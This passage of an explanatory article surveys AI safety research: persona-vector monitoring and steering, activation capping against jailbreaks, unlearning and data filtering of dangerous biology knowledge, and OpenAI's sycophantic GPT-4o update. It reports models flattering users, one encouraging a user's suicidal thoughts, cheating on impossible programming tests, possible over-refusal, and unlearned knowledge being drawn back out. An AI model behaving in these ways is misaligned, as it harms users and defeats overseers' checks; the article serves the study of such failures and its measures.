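3. The researcher averages the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers and takes the difference in means between the two sets, separately for each layer. The result is the persona vector, v, which points towards the trait.

Anthropic worked mainly with three traits it called evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding each vector to the activations made the models show its trait, so the vectors do affect behaviour. But an answer given in the role of a villain differs from a kind one in tone and vocabulary as well as in morals, and subtracting one set of activations from the other can capture all of these differences.

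### Monitoring a model with the vector

A monitor only computes v · h, the strength of the activations h along the persona vector v. Anthropic wrote instructions that encouraged or discouraged each trait to varying degrees, and found that this number, measured before the model began its answer, predicted the trait in that answer.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tested the evil vector on a harder problem in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned four models and saved 468 intermediate versions, or checkpoints. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, and 217 exceeded that threshold. They compared the evil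 vector with a set of seven other directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to their error rates.

| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC | Precision if 5% were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil vector, linear regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 | 17% |
| Seven directions, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 | 17% |
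| Seven directions, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 | 72% |

The evil vector rarely missed a dangerous checkpoint, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. That is good enough for deciding which checkpoints to test properly, since a false alarm only leads to one unnecessary evaluation. Adding directions helped only with methods that can learn more complicated patterns than a linear regression can. The random forest did best. Gradient boosting, another of these methods, missed 2.3% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 11.6% of the safe ones.

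Harmless training can also move the activations a long way. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on matched sets of dangerous and safe advice about extreme sports, the safe advice moved Llama's activations 72% as far as the dangerous advice did. The random forest could tell the two apart, but only on models like those used to calibrate it. On a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers recalibrated it, after which it missed 16.4%. It also gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, its alarm came at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the threshold.

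### Predicting what a dataset will teach

The vector can also give a warning before any training takes place. For each training example, the researcher compares the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given anyway:

projection difference = v · (activations on the dataset's answer − activations on the model's own answer)

The subtraction matters because an example teaches a model little if the model already answers that way. Flattery in the data is a warning sign only if it exceeds the model's usual flattery.

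Anthropic found that this measure predicted well which traits each of its test datasets would induce. It then tested the measure on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the examples with the highest projection differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the lowest usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model removed the examples that openly displayed the trait.

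Persona vectors caught examples that a judge reading the text had passed. For instance, some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. Many confident answers to vague questions can teach a model to guess, even though a person might see nothing wrong with any one of them.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared the projection difference with influence functions, an established method that uses gradients to estimate how each training example changes a model. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,161 with influence functions. A cruder filter, which uses only the first half of the formula and so doesn't need the model's own answer, took 57 seconds. Both shortcuts were competitive with influence functions when the training data resembled the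 situations in which the trait would appear. They were unreliable on maths problems with deliberate mistakes, where the crude filter sometimes failed entirely to find the examples that made the model "evil".

Kowal and colleagues also filtered OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by people, of which about 2–3% is toxic. Training on all of the English part raised a Qwen model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the crude filter rated safest gave the same score for following instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. About 97% of the discarded data was not toxic, but losing it did no measurable harm because the dataset contained far more examples than the model needed to learn to follow instructions. These figures come from the best of many settings and a single capability test, and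 a dataset with rare but important examples would suffer more from such a crude filter.

### Subtracting the vector after training

The same vector must be much more precise for steering than for monitoring. A monitor reduces the activations to one number, and a calibrated threshold can make up for some of the vector's flaws. Steering applies the whole vector to the model's activations, including any tone, vocabulary or other unintended traits left in it by the subtraction.

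Anthropic first trained models on data that induced bad traits, then subtracted the vectors while the models ran. This weakened the traits, but it also reduced general ability as measured by MMLU. Two of the researchers, Chen and Arditi (2025), measured the side effects more closely on a harmless task in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught Qwen 2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also made up more answers to other questions. Subtracting enough of the hallucination vector to bring made-up answers back to their original level cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%.

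The loss makes sense given what the vector measures. A newly learned fact and an invented one are both statements the model would not have made before, so pushing it away from uncertain statements suppresses some of each. More generally, the later layers of a network learned to work with activations in their usual range, and a constant push can move the activations outside that range.

Vectors extracted in one setting may also work badly in another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that traits appeared much less strongly when the model was summarising texts or writing emails than when it was responding to the kind of prompts used to extract the vectors. Combining up to four vectors made the text less coherent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) concludes that persona vectors are better for showing what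 training has done to a model than for controlling it.

### Why adding an unwanted trait can prevent it

Anthropic's other method, preventative steering, adds the unwanted vector while the model trains and removes it afterwards. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, but simple arithmetic explains it better. Suppose a model has a sycophancy level of 1, and its training data fit best at a level of 5. Training adjusts the weights until their own contribution, plus whatever the researcher adds, comes to 5:

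| Added during training | Change made by training | Level after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 | −1 |

With 4 added, training on the data no longer makes the weights more sycophantic. With 6 added, training has to counteract the vector, and the model ends up less sycophantic than it began. Real training changes far more than one number, but Grant and colleagues found the predicted reversal in six traits and four models. Adding the vector made the training signal along the trait's direction weaken the trait instead of strengthening it. Removing this part of the signal reduced the protection but did not eliminate it, so the arithmetic is only part of the explanation.

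Preventative steering avoids the main drawback of subtracting the vector later, because nothing is added to the finished model's activations. The weights can also adapt to the disturbance throughout training. In Chen and Arditi's experiment, preventative steering brought made-up answers back to their original level while the model kept 79% accuracy on the new facts, instead of 37%, and its MMLU score held steady.

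Using it by mistake also seems fairly safe. Chen and Arditi tried it on harmless medical data that did not induce any of the traits, as a developer might do after a false alarm. MMLU scores hardly changed, and sycophancy and hallucination fell to almost zero.

### What MMLU did not show

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found other side effects. Grant and colleagues trained a model on "evil" answers written entirely in capital letters, to see whether it could learn the harmless habit without the harmful one. Preventative steering cut the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, but the share of capital letters also fell, from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the evil but stopped the model learning to write in capitals. The vector evidently interferes with other things the model learns from the same examples.

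In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found that preventative steering was excellent at stopping emergent misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could prevent a model from learning its task at all. One likely reason is that the model then learns from its own answers, and a model pushed towards evil may produce few worth rewarding. Mixing carefully chosen examples of good behaviour into the training data worked best overall.

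The effect on refusals is harder to interpret. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that induced hallucination or sycophancy, with increasing amounts of preventative steering. MMLU varied by at most about five points and coherence held up. On Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the hallucination vector changed vulnerability to attacks much more than it changed hallucination. The success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score only fell to 77.3%.

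Part of this gain may be a real improvement in safety, since the hallucination data had itself made the models easier to attack. But some of it could be over-refusal, because Tang and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest and did not measure refusals of harmless requests. The sycophancy vector had less consistent effects. On a larger Qwen model, the attack success rate was 48% with or without steering, while compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes may be chance.

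Preventative steering also reduced the targeted traits much less here than in Anthropic's experiments. This may be because Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer.

### Correcting only what falls below a threshold

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a form of steering that depends on the model's current activations. They had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and subtracted each model's average activations in these roles from its average when it behaved as usual. The result is a direction called the assistant axis, and a model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its trained manner.

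In simulated conversations, models stayed close to their usual assistant manner while helping with code or editing. They drifted away from it when users shared emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. After one such drift, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. But distance from the usual manner predicts harm only moderately. After a role-playing turn, a model's position on the axis that measures this distance correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered the next harmful question, which accounts for 15–27% of the variation. A model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, but is much less likely to help with a crime.

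With such an imprecise signal, pushing every answer towards the assistant would change many harmless ones. Lu and colleagues instead used activation capping, which sets a minimum τ along the axis. With v scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h + max(0, τ − v · h) × v

If τ is 10, an answer at 12 stays as it is, an answer at 9.5 moves by 0.5 and an answer at 4 moves by 6. Constant steering strong enough to correct the answer at 4 would move all three by 6. Capping therefore limits the harm from false alarms, because it leaves answers above the threshold alone and barely changes those just below it, where a detector is most likely to be wrong.

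With the best settings, capping reduced harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, so the true benefit is probably somewhat smaller. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working.

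The cap also intervenes more often than the phrase "outside the normal range" suggests. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of a sample that included a lot of role-playing, which is close to the average for the model's ordinary answers. If those answers follow a bell curve, a threshold at their average would move half of them, and the average push across all answers would be 0.40 standard deviations. A threshold two standard deviations lower would move only 2.3% of them, with an average push of less than 0.01. Lu and colleagues tried a much lower threshold, the 1st percentile, but it gave a worse balance of safety and capability, so the protection seems to depend on moving many ordinary answers slightly.

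The cap would make larger corrections on some harmless requests. Asking a model to write in a particular author's voice also moves it away from the assistant, and none of the four capability tests covers fiction or role-play. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis in 31 languages from the same Qwen model. The model's normal state was above a minimum set in English when it worked in English, but below that minimum in all 30 other languages, usually furthest below in those with the least text online. The cap would therefore treat ordinary behaviour in Swahili as drift and repeatedly correct it. Yoo and colleagues did not test how this affects the answers, but a developer who checked capability only in English would miss any effect.

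A condition is also not always necessary. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used capping to stop Qwen 3.5 27B from cheating on programming tasks with impossible tests. Capping reduced cheating from 27% to 3% or less, with no significant loss on solvable problems. Constantly adding a different vector did slightly better. It eliminated cheating, and the model completed 82% of the solvable problems, compared with 75% before. They had trained that vector to make honest answers more likely when added at every step, instead of computing it as a difference between averages. They tested only one model, but the result suggests that a condition matters most when the vector represents much besides the trait.

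## Unlearning dangerous knowledge without losing its harmless neighbours

Persona vectors are meant to change how a model behaves, but in a few subjects developers worry about the knowledge it contains, because someone who gets past its refusals could use that knowledge to do great harm. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge so that even a jailbroken model cannot supply it. This is harder than editing a single fact, because a dangerous part of biology is closely related to work that doctors and researchers do every day, with no obvious line between them.

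### How RMU works

Publishing an exam on how to make a weapon would be unsafe, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote multiple-choice questions about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of dangerous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They published 3,668 questions and withheld another 122 biology questions as too sensitive. The models they tested scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute.

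Their unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model on two collections of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject, and the retain set covers other things. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

forget loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

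Here h_new is the list of activations at one layer of the model being trained, and h_old is the same list in an untouched copy. The vector u is a fixed random direction of length 1, and c sets how far training pushes the activations in that direction. The forget loss moves the activations on dangerous text towards c·u, which carries no information about the text, and later layers process activations that large poorly. The retain loss keeps the activations on other text close to their values in the untouched copy, and α sets the weight of this loss.

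| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Guessing would score 25%, so RMU removed most of the measurable knowledge. It lowered the MMLU score by only one or two points. Three earlier methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr removed less knowledge and lowered the MMLU score by 7 to 17 points.

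### What the retain set leaves unprotected

The retain loss penalises changes only on text in the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this set, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because training on close neighbours risked reteaching the model what it was supposed to forget. So they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If only one passage in 1,000 in such a collection concerns viruses, RMU can scramble everything the model computes about harmless virology while hardly raising the retain loss.

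Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security. The overall MMLU score was unlikely to reveal this loss because it covers 57 subjects. If a model fell from 50% to 25% in two of them, with every subject counting equally, its average would drop by 2 × 25/57, or 0.9 points, which is close to Zephyr's actual drop of 1.0.

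Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, built a test for this damage. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless expert-level questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, on the same topics as WMDP. They then compared RMU with four other fine-tuning methods. These are the biology results for Zephyr:

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | School and college biology | Harmless neighbours |
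|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 52.7% | 57.7% | 36% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 28% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 26% |
| simNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 67% |

RMU lowered Zephyr's score by one point on MMLU and three on school and college biology, but by 51 on the harmless neighbours of the dangerous knowledge. SimNPO preserved more harmless knowledge than any other method tested, but also more dangerous knowledge. On Llama 3 8B, RMU reduced the score on the harmless neighbours to 26% and the MMLU score from 60% to 40%. Diamant and colleagues used the original developers' version of RMU for Zephyr but had to find their own settings for Llama, which may explain some of the difference between the two models.

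The choice of harmless questions can even reverse a ranking. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) proposes a single score for unlearning, which multiplies what the model has forgotten by what it has kept, after correcting both for guessing:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25)

score = (1 − corrected accuracy on the dangerous subject) × corrected accuracy on the rest

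The ranking of the five methods in the table depends on which test is used for the knowledge the model should keep. RMU comes first with 0.40 and simNPO last with 0.22 when that test is MMLU, but simNPO comes first with 0.41 and RMU gets 0.27 when the test covers the harmless neighbours.

The new questions have weaknesses. A human expert checked the cybersecurity ones, but only language models checked the biology ones. A small model from 2023 also answered a surprisingly high 98% of supposedly expert questions correctly. The wrong options were probably easy to rule out, so the score may reflect whether a model can still handle this kind of text more than how much biology it knows. Even so, a model that can no longer answer easy questions is seriously damaged.

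The choice of forget set also affects the damage. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026) studied requests to stop a model reproducing particular songs and books. The person making the request rarely knows which training documents contain the text. After unlearning a forget set chosen by matching words or exact passages, the model often still reproduced the work. A forget set chosen with the evaluation in mind almost completely stopped the reproduction, but also made the model worse on works nobody had asked it to forget.

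### Do SAE features allow a finer cut?

RMU pushes all the activations on dangerous text in one random direction. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises it for disturbing features indiscriminately when dangerous and harmless knowledge share activations. Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a solution, because a researcher could suppress only the features of the dangerous subject.

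In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models. They discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the forget set. Whenever one of the top features became active, they forced it to a negative value, because setting it to zero had no effect. On one question, the model still gave the right answer with over 99% probability when the feature was at zero. At about −20, it gave a wrong answer with over 99% probability, which may be worse for an honest user than a refusal.

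With enough features, this method removed about as much dangerous knowledge as RMU. It disturbed the model's handling of ordinary web text less, but reduced accuracy more on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Those questions covered American history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they did not measure the effect on harmless biology knowledge. In the older model, pushing in random directions worked as well as pushing along the chosen features. The features evidently helped there by detecting the subject, after which any large disturbance would have spoiled the answer. In the newer model, the chosen directions worked much better than random ones.

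Other researchers have since reported more precise results. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is one example, though it too used a subset of MMLU to measure what the model kept. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), Chen, Cao and colleagues present FeatureErase, which uses features to choose individual weights to set to zero. They first taught two Gemma 2 models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a made-up person's social security number, and then tried to erase them. After FeatureErase, the model failed on about 80% of questions about these facts, compared with 65% after a method that removes whole neurons. On rephrased questions, the failure rates were about 70% and 25%. The model still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after FeatureErase, compared with 20% after the other method.

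This is a large improvement over a method that badly damaged the model. But an invented number is about the easiest thing to remove cleanly, because nothing else the model knows depends on it. Virology would probably be harder to remove because it is connected to vaccines, immunology and much of medicine.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) takes on a harder task, removing whole concepts such as Harry Potter, golf or uranium. Its method, PISCES, uses an SAE to break the output weights of the feed-forward modules into features. It finds the weights that strongly express the concept, sets the concept's features in those weights to negative values and reconstructs the weights. The paper also tests the model on subjects close to each concept, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. The table shows averages over 11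 concepts, as a percentage of the original model's score. The last column gives accuracy on the erased concept after a test of whether the knowledge returns.

| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Erased concept, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
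| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 103.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report an improvement in precision of up to 31%, which is roughly PISCES's lead over ELM on Gemma. Its lead over RMU on similar subjects was 7 points on Gemma and 1 point on Llama, with error margins of about 5 points on each score. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later compared PISCES and RMU on eight concepts and also found them about equally effective at removing a concept. PISCES's clearer advantage is that less of the knowledge came back, though a good deal still did.

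PISCES also needs features that match the concept. It worked best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features of their own, and worse on uranium, which did not. Erasing concepts that required changes to many features tended to lower MMLU scores more. This is discouraging for removing dangerous knowledge, since an SAE is unlikely to have learned a feature that separates the dangerous parts of virology from the rest.

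### Whether the knowledge has gone

Most evaluations count unlearning as a success if the model stops giving the right answers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this behavioural suppression and distinguishes it from weakening the knowledge inside the network and from truly forgetting it. It classes most fine-tuning methods as suppression and considers true forgetting an unsolved problem. Suppressed knowledge can return, sometimes after further training on unrelated subjects. In tests by Diamant and colleagues, two methods with almost the same WMDP score gave very different results under deliberate attempts to draw the knowledge out. The model unlearned with one method still scored near chance, while the other model regained most of the knowledge it had seemed to lose.

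*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that an unlearned model should be compared with one retrained without the unwanted data. If the aim is only to stop correct answers, a method can do well by making the model refuse or produce nonsense. A retrained model would instead answer like someone who had never studied the subject.

That person might do better than 25% on WMDP, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on its biology questions, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance*. A model that scores close to 25% can no longer exploit such clues, which suggests that the repair has disrupted how it reads the questions. Other evidence for this is that one of Farrell and colleagues' models answered "A" to 62% of the questions after RMU. When Diamant and colleagues changed how they presented the harmless neighbours to Llama,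 it scored exactly 25% after four of the five methods, as it would if it always picked the same letter. For ELM on Zephyr, changing the presentation raised the score from 28% to 93%, so the model still had most of that harmless knowledge, though its users would often have been unable to get it.

Newer metrics look at the facts around the target. *GONE* (2026) checks whether a model can still work out a forgotten fact from rephrasings, reversed questions or chains of related facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) runs a similar check and also tests for side effects by sampling, for each target, 30 facts within three steps of it in a database of linked facts and measuring how many the model still knows. The ordinary score therefore includes damage to neighbours. This method works better for facts that fit in such a database than for skills like diagnosing an infection.

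### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to the WMDP biology questions. The first stage of their filter flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, a figure given by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project. In the second stage, a small classifier can estimate the probability that each flagged document is dangerous and remove those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous documents but also more harmless ones.

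O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a final stage with more specialist text. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share deleted there to 4.96%, so it would have kept 47% of the documents the strong filter removed there. If the classifier was right about those documents, the word list was only about 53% precise.

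O'Brien and colleagues detected no loss of general ability on tests of common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and the MMLU subjects outside biology, and the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on the dangerous subject more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. However, O'Brien and colleagues scored school and college biology separately and left virology and medical genetics out of both that score and the general one, because those two subjects overlap too much with WMDP. Those are the subjects where one would expect a filter that removes too much to do harm. They acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

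Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering out such text reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to guessing, and preserved useful abilities. An unofficial summary gives the scores as 33.7% before and 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, the margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which matches the 33%. The unfiltered model's score was already low, so this is modest evidence about how filtering would affect a model that scores much higher without it.

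*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, so a mistake can remove a few words rather than a whole article. It tested this on medicine. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with one 7,000th of the computing power, and the effect grew with the size of the model. This suggests that filtering could remove a dangerous subject from a large model, but also that a badly aimed filter could remove a useful subject just as thoroughly.

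### When losing harmless knowledge is worth it

Filtering can work as a repair without high precision. If the training data contains thousands of other texts that teach the same harmless biology, losing one of them does almost no harm, while a dangerous document that gets through could contribute to a catastrophe. With side effects of H = 1 and a benefit of B = 100, as in the earlier example, a word list that is wrong about half the time is more than good enough.

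But this treats each document separately, and a filter's mistakes are not spread evenly. Harmless texts about viruses use many of the same words as dangerous ones, so a word list will tend to remove both. Losing a random 8% of all documents would hardly matter, but losing most of those about one branch of medicine would, because each deletion leaves fewer texts that cover the same material. H is therefore small for the first harmless virology paper removed and large for the last. A developer who wants to remove a lot of text should test the model on the nearest harmless subjects, and raise the threshold if its scores begin to fall.

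The damage to neighbouring knowledge is easier to see with unlearning, and so is the trade-off. Suppose people ask a model 1,000 harmless expert questions in biology for every dangerous one. Based on Diamant and colleagues' results for Zephyr, RMU would spoil about 510 of the harmless answers and prevent, on average, 0.34 correct answers to dangerous questions, or about 1,500 harmless answers lost for each dangerous one prevented. Most people would accept this only to prevent something as grave as a pandemic.

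Li and colleagues wrote WMDP questions on chemistry but did not try to unlearn the subject, because they were less certain that the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability. They included questions on a field of virus research that is also important for gene therapy, because they judged that the public would gain little from wide access to it. Gene therapy researchers might disagree. They also point out that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers, since both need to understand how attacks work.

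Their answer is to give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for filtered models, which can still use dangerous information in the prompt. A company could connect these models to a specialist database for trusted users. Both arrangements require the company to check who its users are, and neither works for a model whose weights anyone can download. They would probably suit a large research institute better than a student, or a doctor at a small hospital who needs an answer about a rare infection. The database idea also rests on tests in which the prompt included a passage that made the answer obvious. Expertise is more than looking things up, so a model that never learned virology may do badly on a problem whose answer isn't stated directly in any document.

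If honest users can easily find the lost knowledge elsewhere, attackers often can too, so removing it from the model protects people less. Li and colleagues say that a low-skilled person could find much of the knowledge in some of their biology categories through ordinary online sources. The case for a crude repair is strongest where the harmless material is easy to replace and the dangerous material is not, or where a company can restore access for some people and withhold it from others.

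## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Most of the repairs described so far were experiments, so researchers could measure the damage before anyone relied on the model. In April 2025, the side effects reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company wanted to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had sensed a problem before the release, but the test results looked good and OpenAI went ahead.

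### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI updates a model by first fine-tuning it on ideal answers and then using reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, several reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

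The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Two changes that are harmless on their own could do this together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If one new signal gets a quarter of the weight, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.85 to 0.68. If both get a quarter, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. Testing either change alone would not have revealed the problem. I invented these numbers because OpenAI's accounts give no weights, and not all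 the real changes were reward signals.

The result went beyond compliments. OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### The decision to release it

The update generally did well on OpenAI's tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination, but mainly to track progress. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed this risk in GPT-4o for some time.

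*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful, which OpenAI compared in A/B tests on different groups of users. A version called HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

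The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees told them the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI described, and a few days of targeted testing could have confirmed it.

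OpenAI decided to launch because the users who tried the update had liked it. It later said this was the wrong call. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward signal. If people reward flattery, that feedback will favour a flattering model both in training and in the test. Choosing the most popular of several candidates adds to the effect. The testers' unease came from a different kind of evidence, so it deserved more weight than a vague concern usually would.

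An A/B test of ordinary size would also have missed rare but serious harm. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 100,000 users per version, that would be 70 people in each group. If a new version raised the number to 77, the increase would be well within the random variation of about 12. OpenAI was also not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

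### What a delay and a bad release would cost

Stopping a release for every vague complaint would block many improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, for example, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, and that a team including Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. Yet *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users called it neutered and complained that it had forgotten their rapport. If OpenAI had cancelled the release because of such complaints, it would have kept the more dangerous model.

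Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 9 of those and 45 of the 90 good ones. Only 9 of their 54 warnings are then correct, a precision of 17%. Whether that is enough depends on the response. If D is the cost of holding back a good update and L is the cost of releasing a bad one, holding back pays when

p > D / (D + L)

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If a good update is worth two cents a week to each of them, a week's delay costs $10 million. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so if it cancelled one, users might wait ten weeks for the next, at a cost of $100 million.

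A bad update that lasts five days and makes answers worse by the same two cents per user per week costs about $7 million in ordinary annoyance. The serious harm is much harder to estimate. At 0.07%, about 350,000 of the 500 million users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. The update would harm 3,500 people if it made one in 100 of them worse, or 350 if it made one in 1,000 worse. The table uses $50,000 per case for treatment and lost work, which is probably too low.

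| People seriously harmed | Cost of a bad release | Two-day delay pays above | One-week delay pays above | Cancelling pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | $182 million | 1.5% | 5% | 35% |
| 350 | $25 million | 10% | 29% | 80% |

A warning that is right 17% of the time justifies a two-day delay in both rows and a week's delay in the first, but not cancelling the update in either. The estimate assumes that the investigation would find the fault. If it succeeded only half the time, a week's delay in the first row would be justified for warnings that are right more than 10% of the time, so it would still be justified at 17%.

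Whether a short delay was worthwhile depends almost entirely on how many vulnerable people were harmed. OpenAI was not measuring that number, which was a good reason to prefer the delay, because a few days of testing would have been a minor inconvenience even if the harm had turned out to be small.

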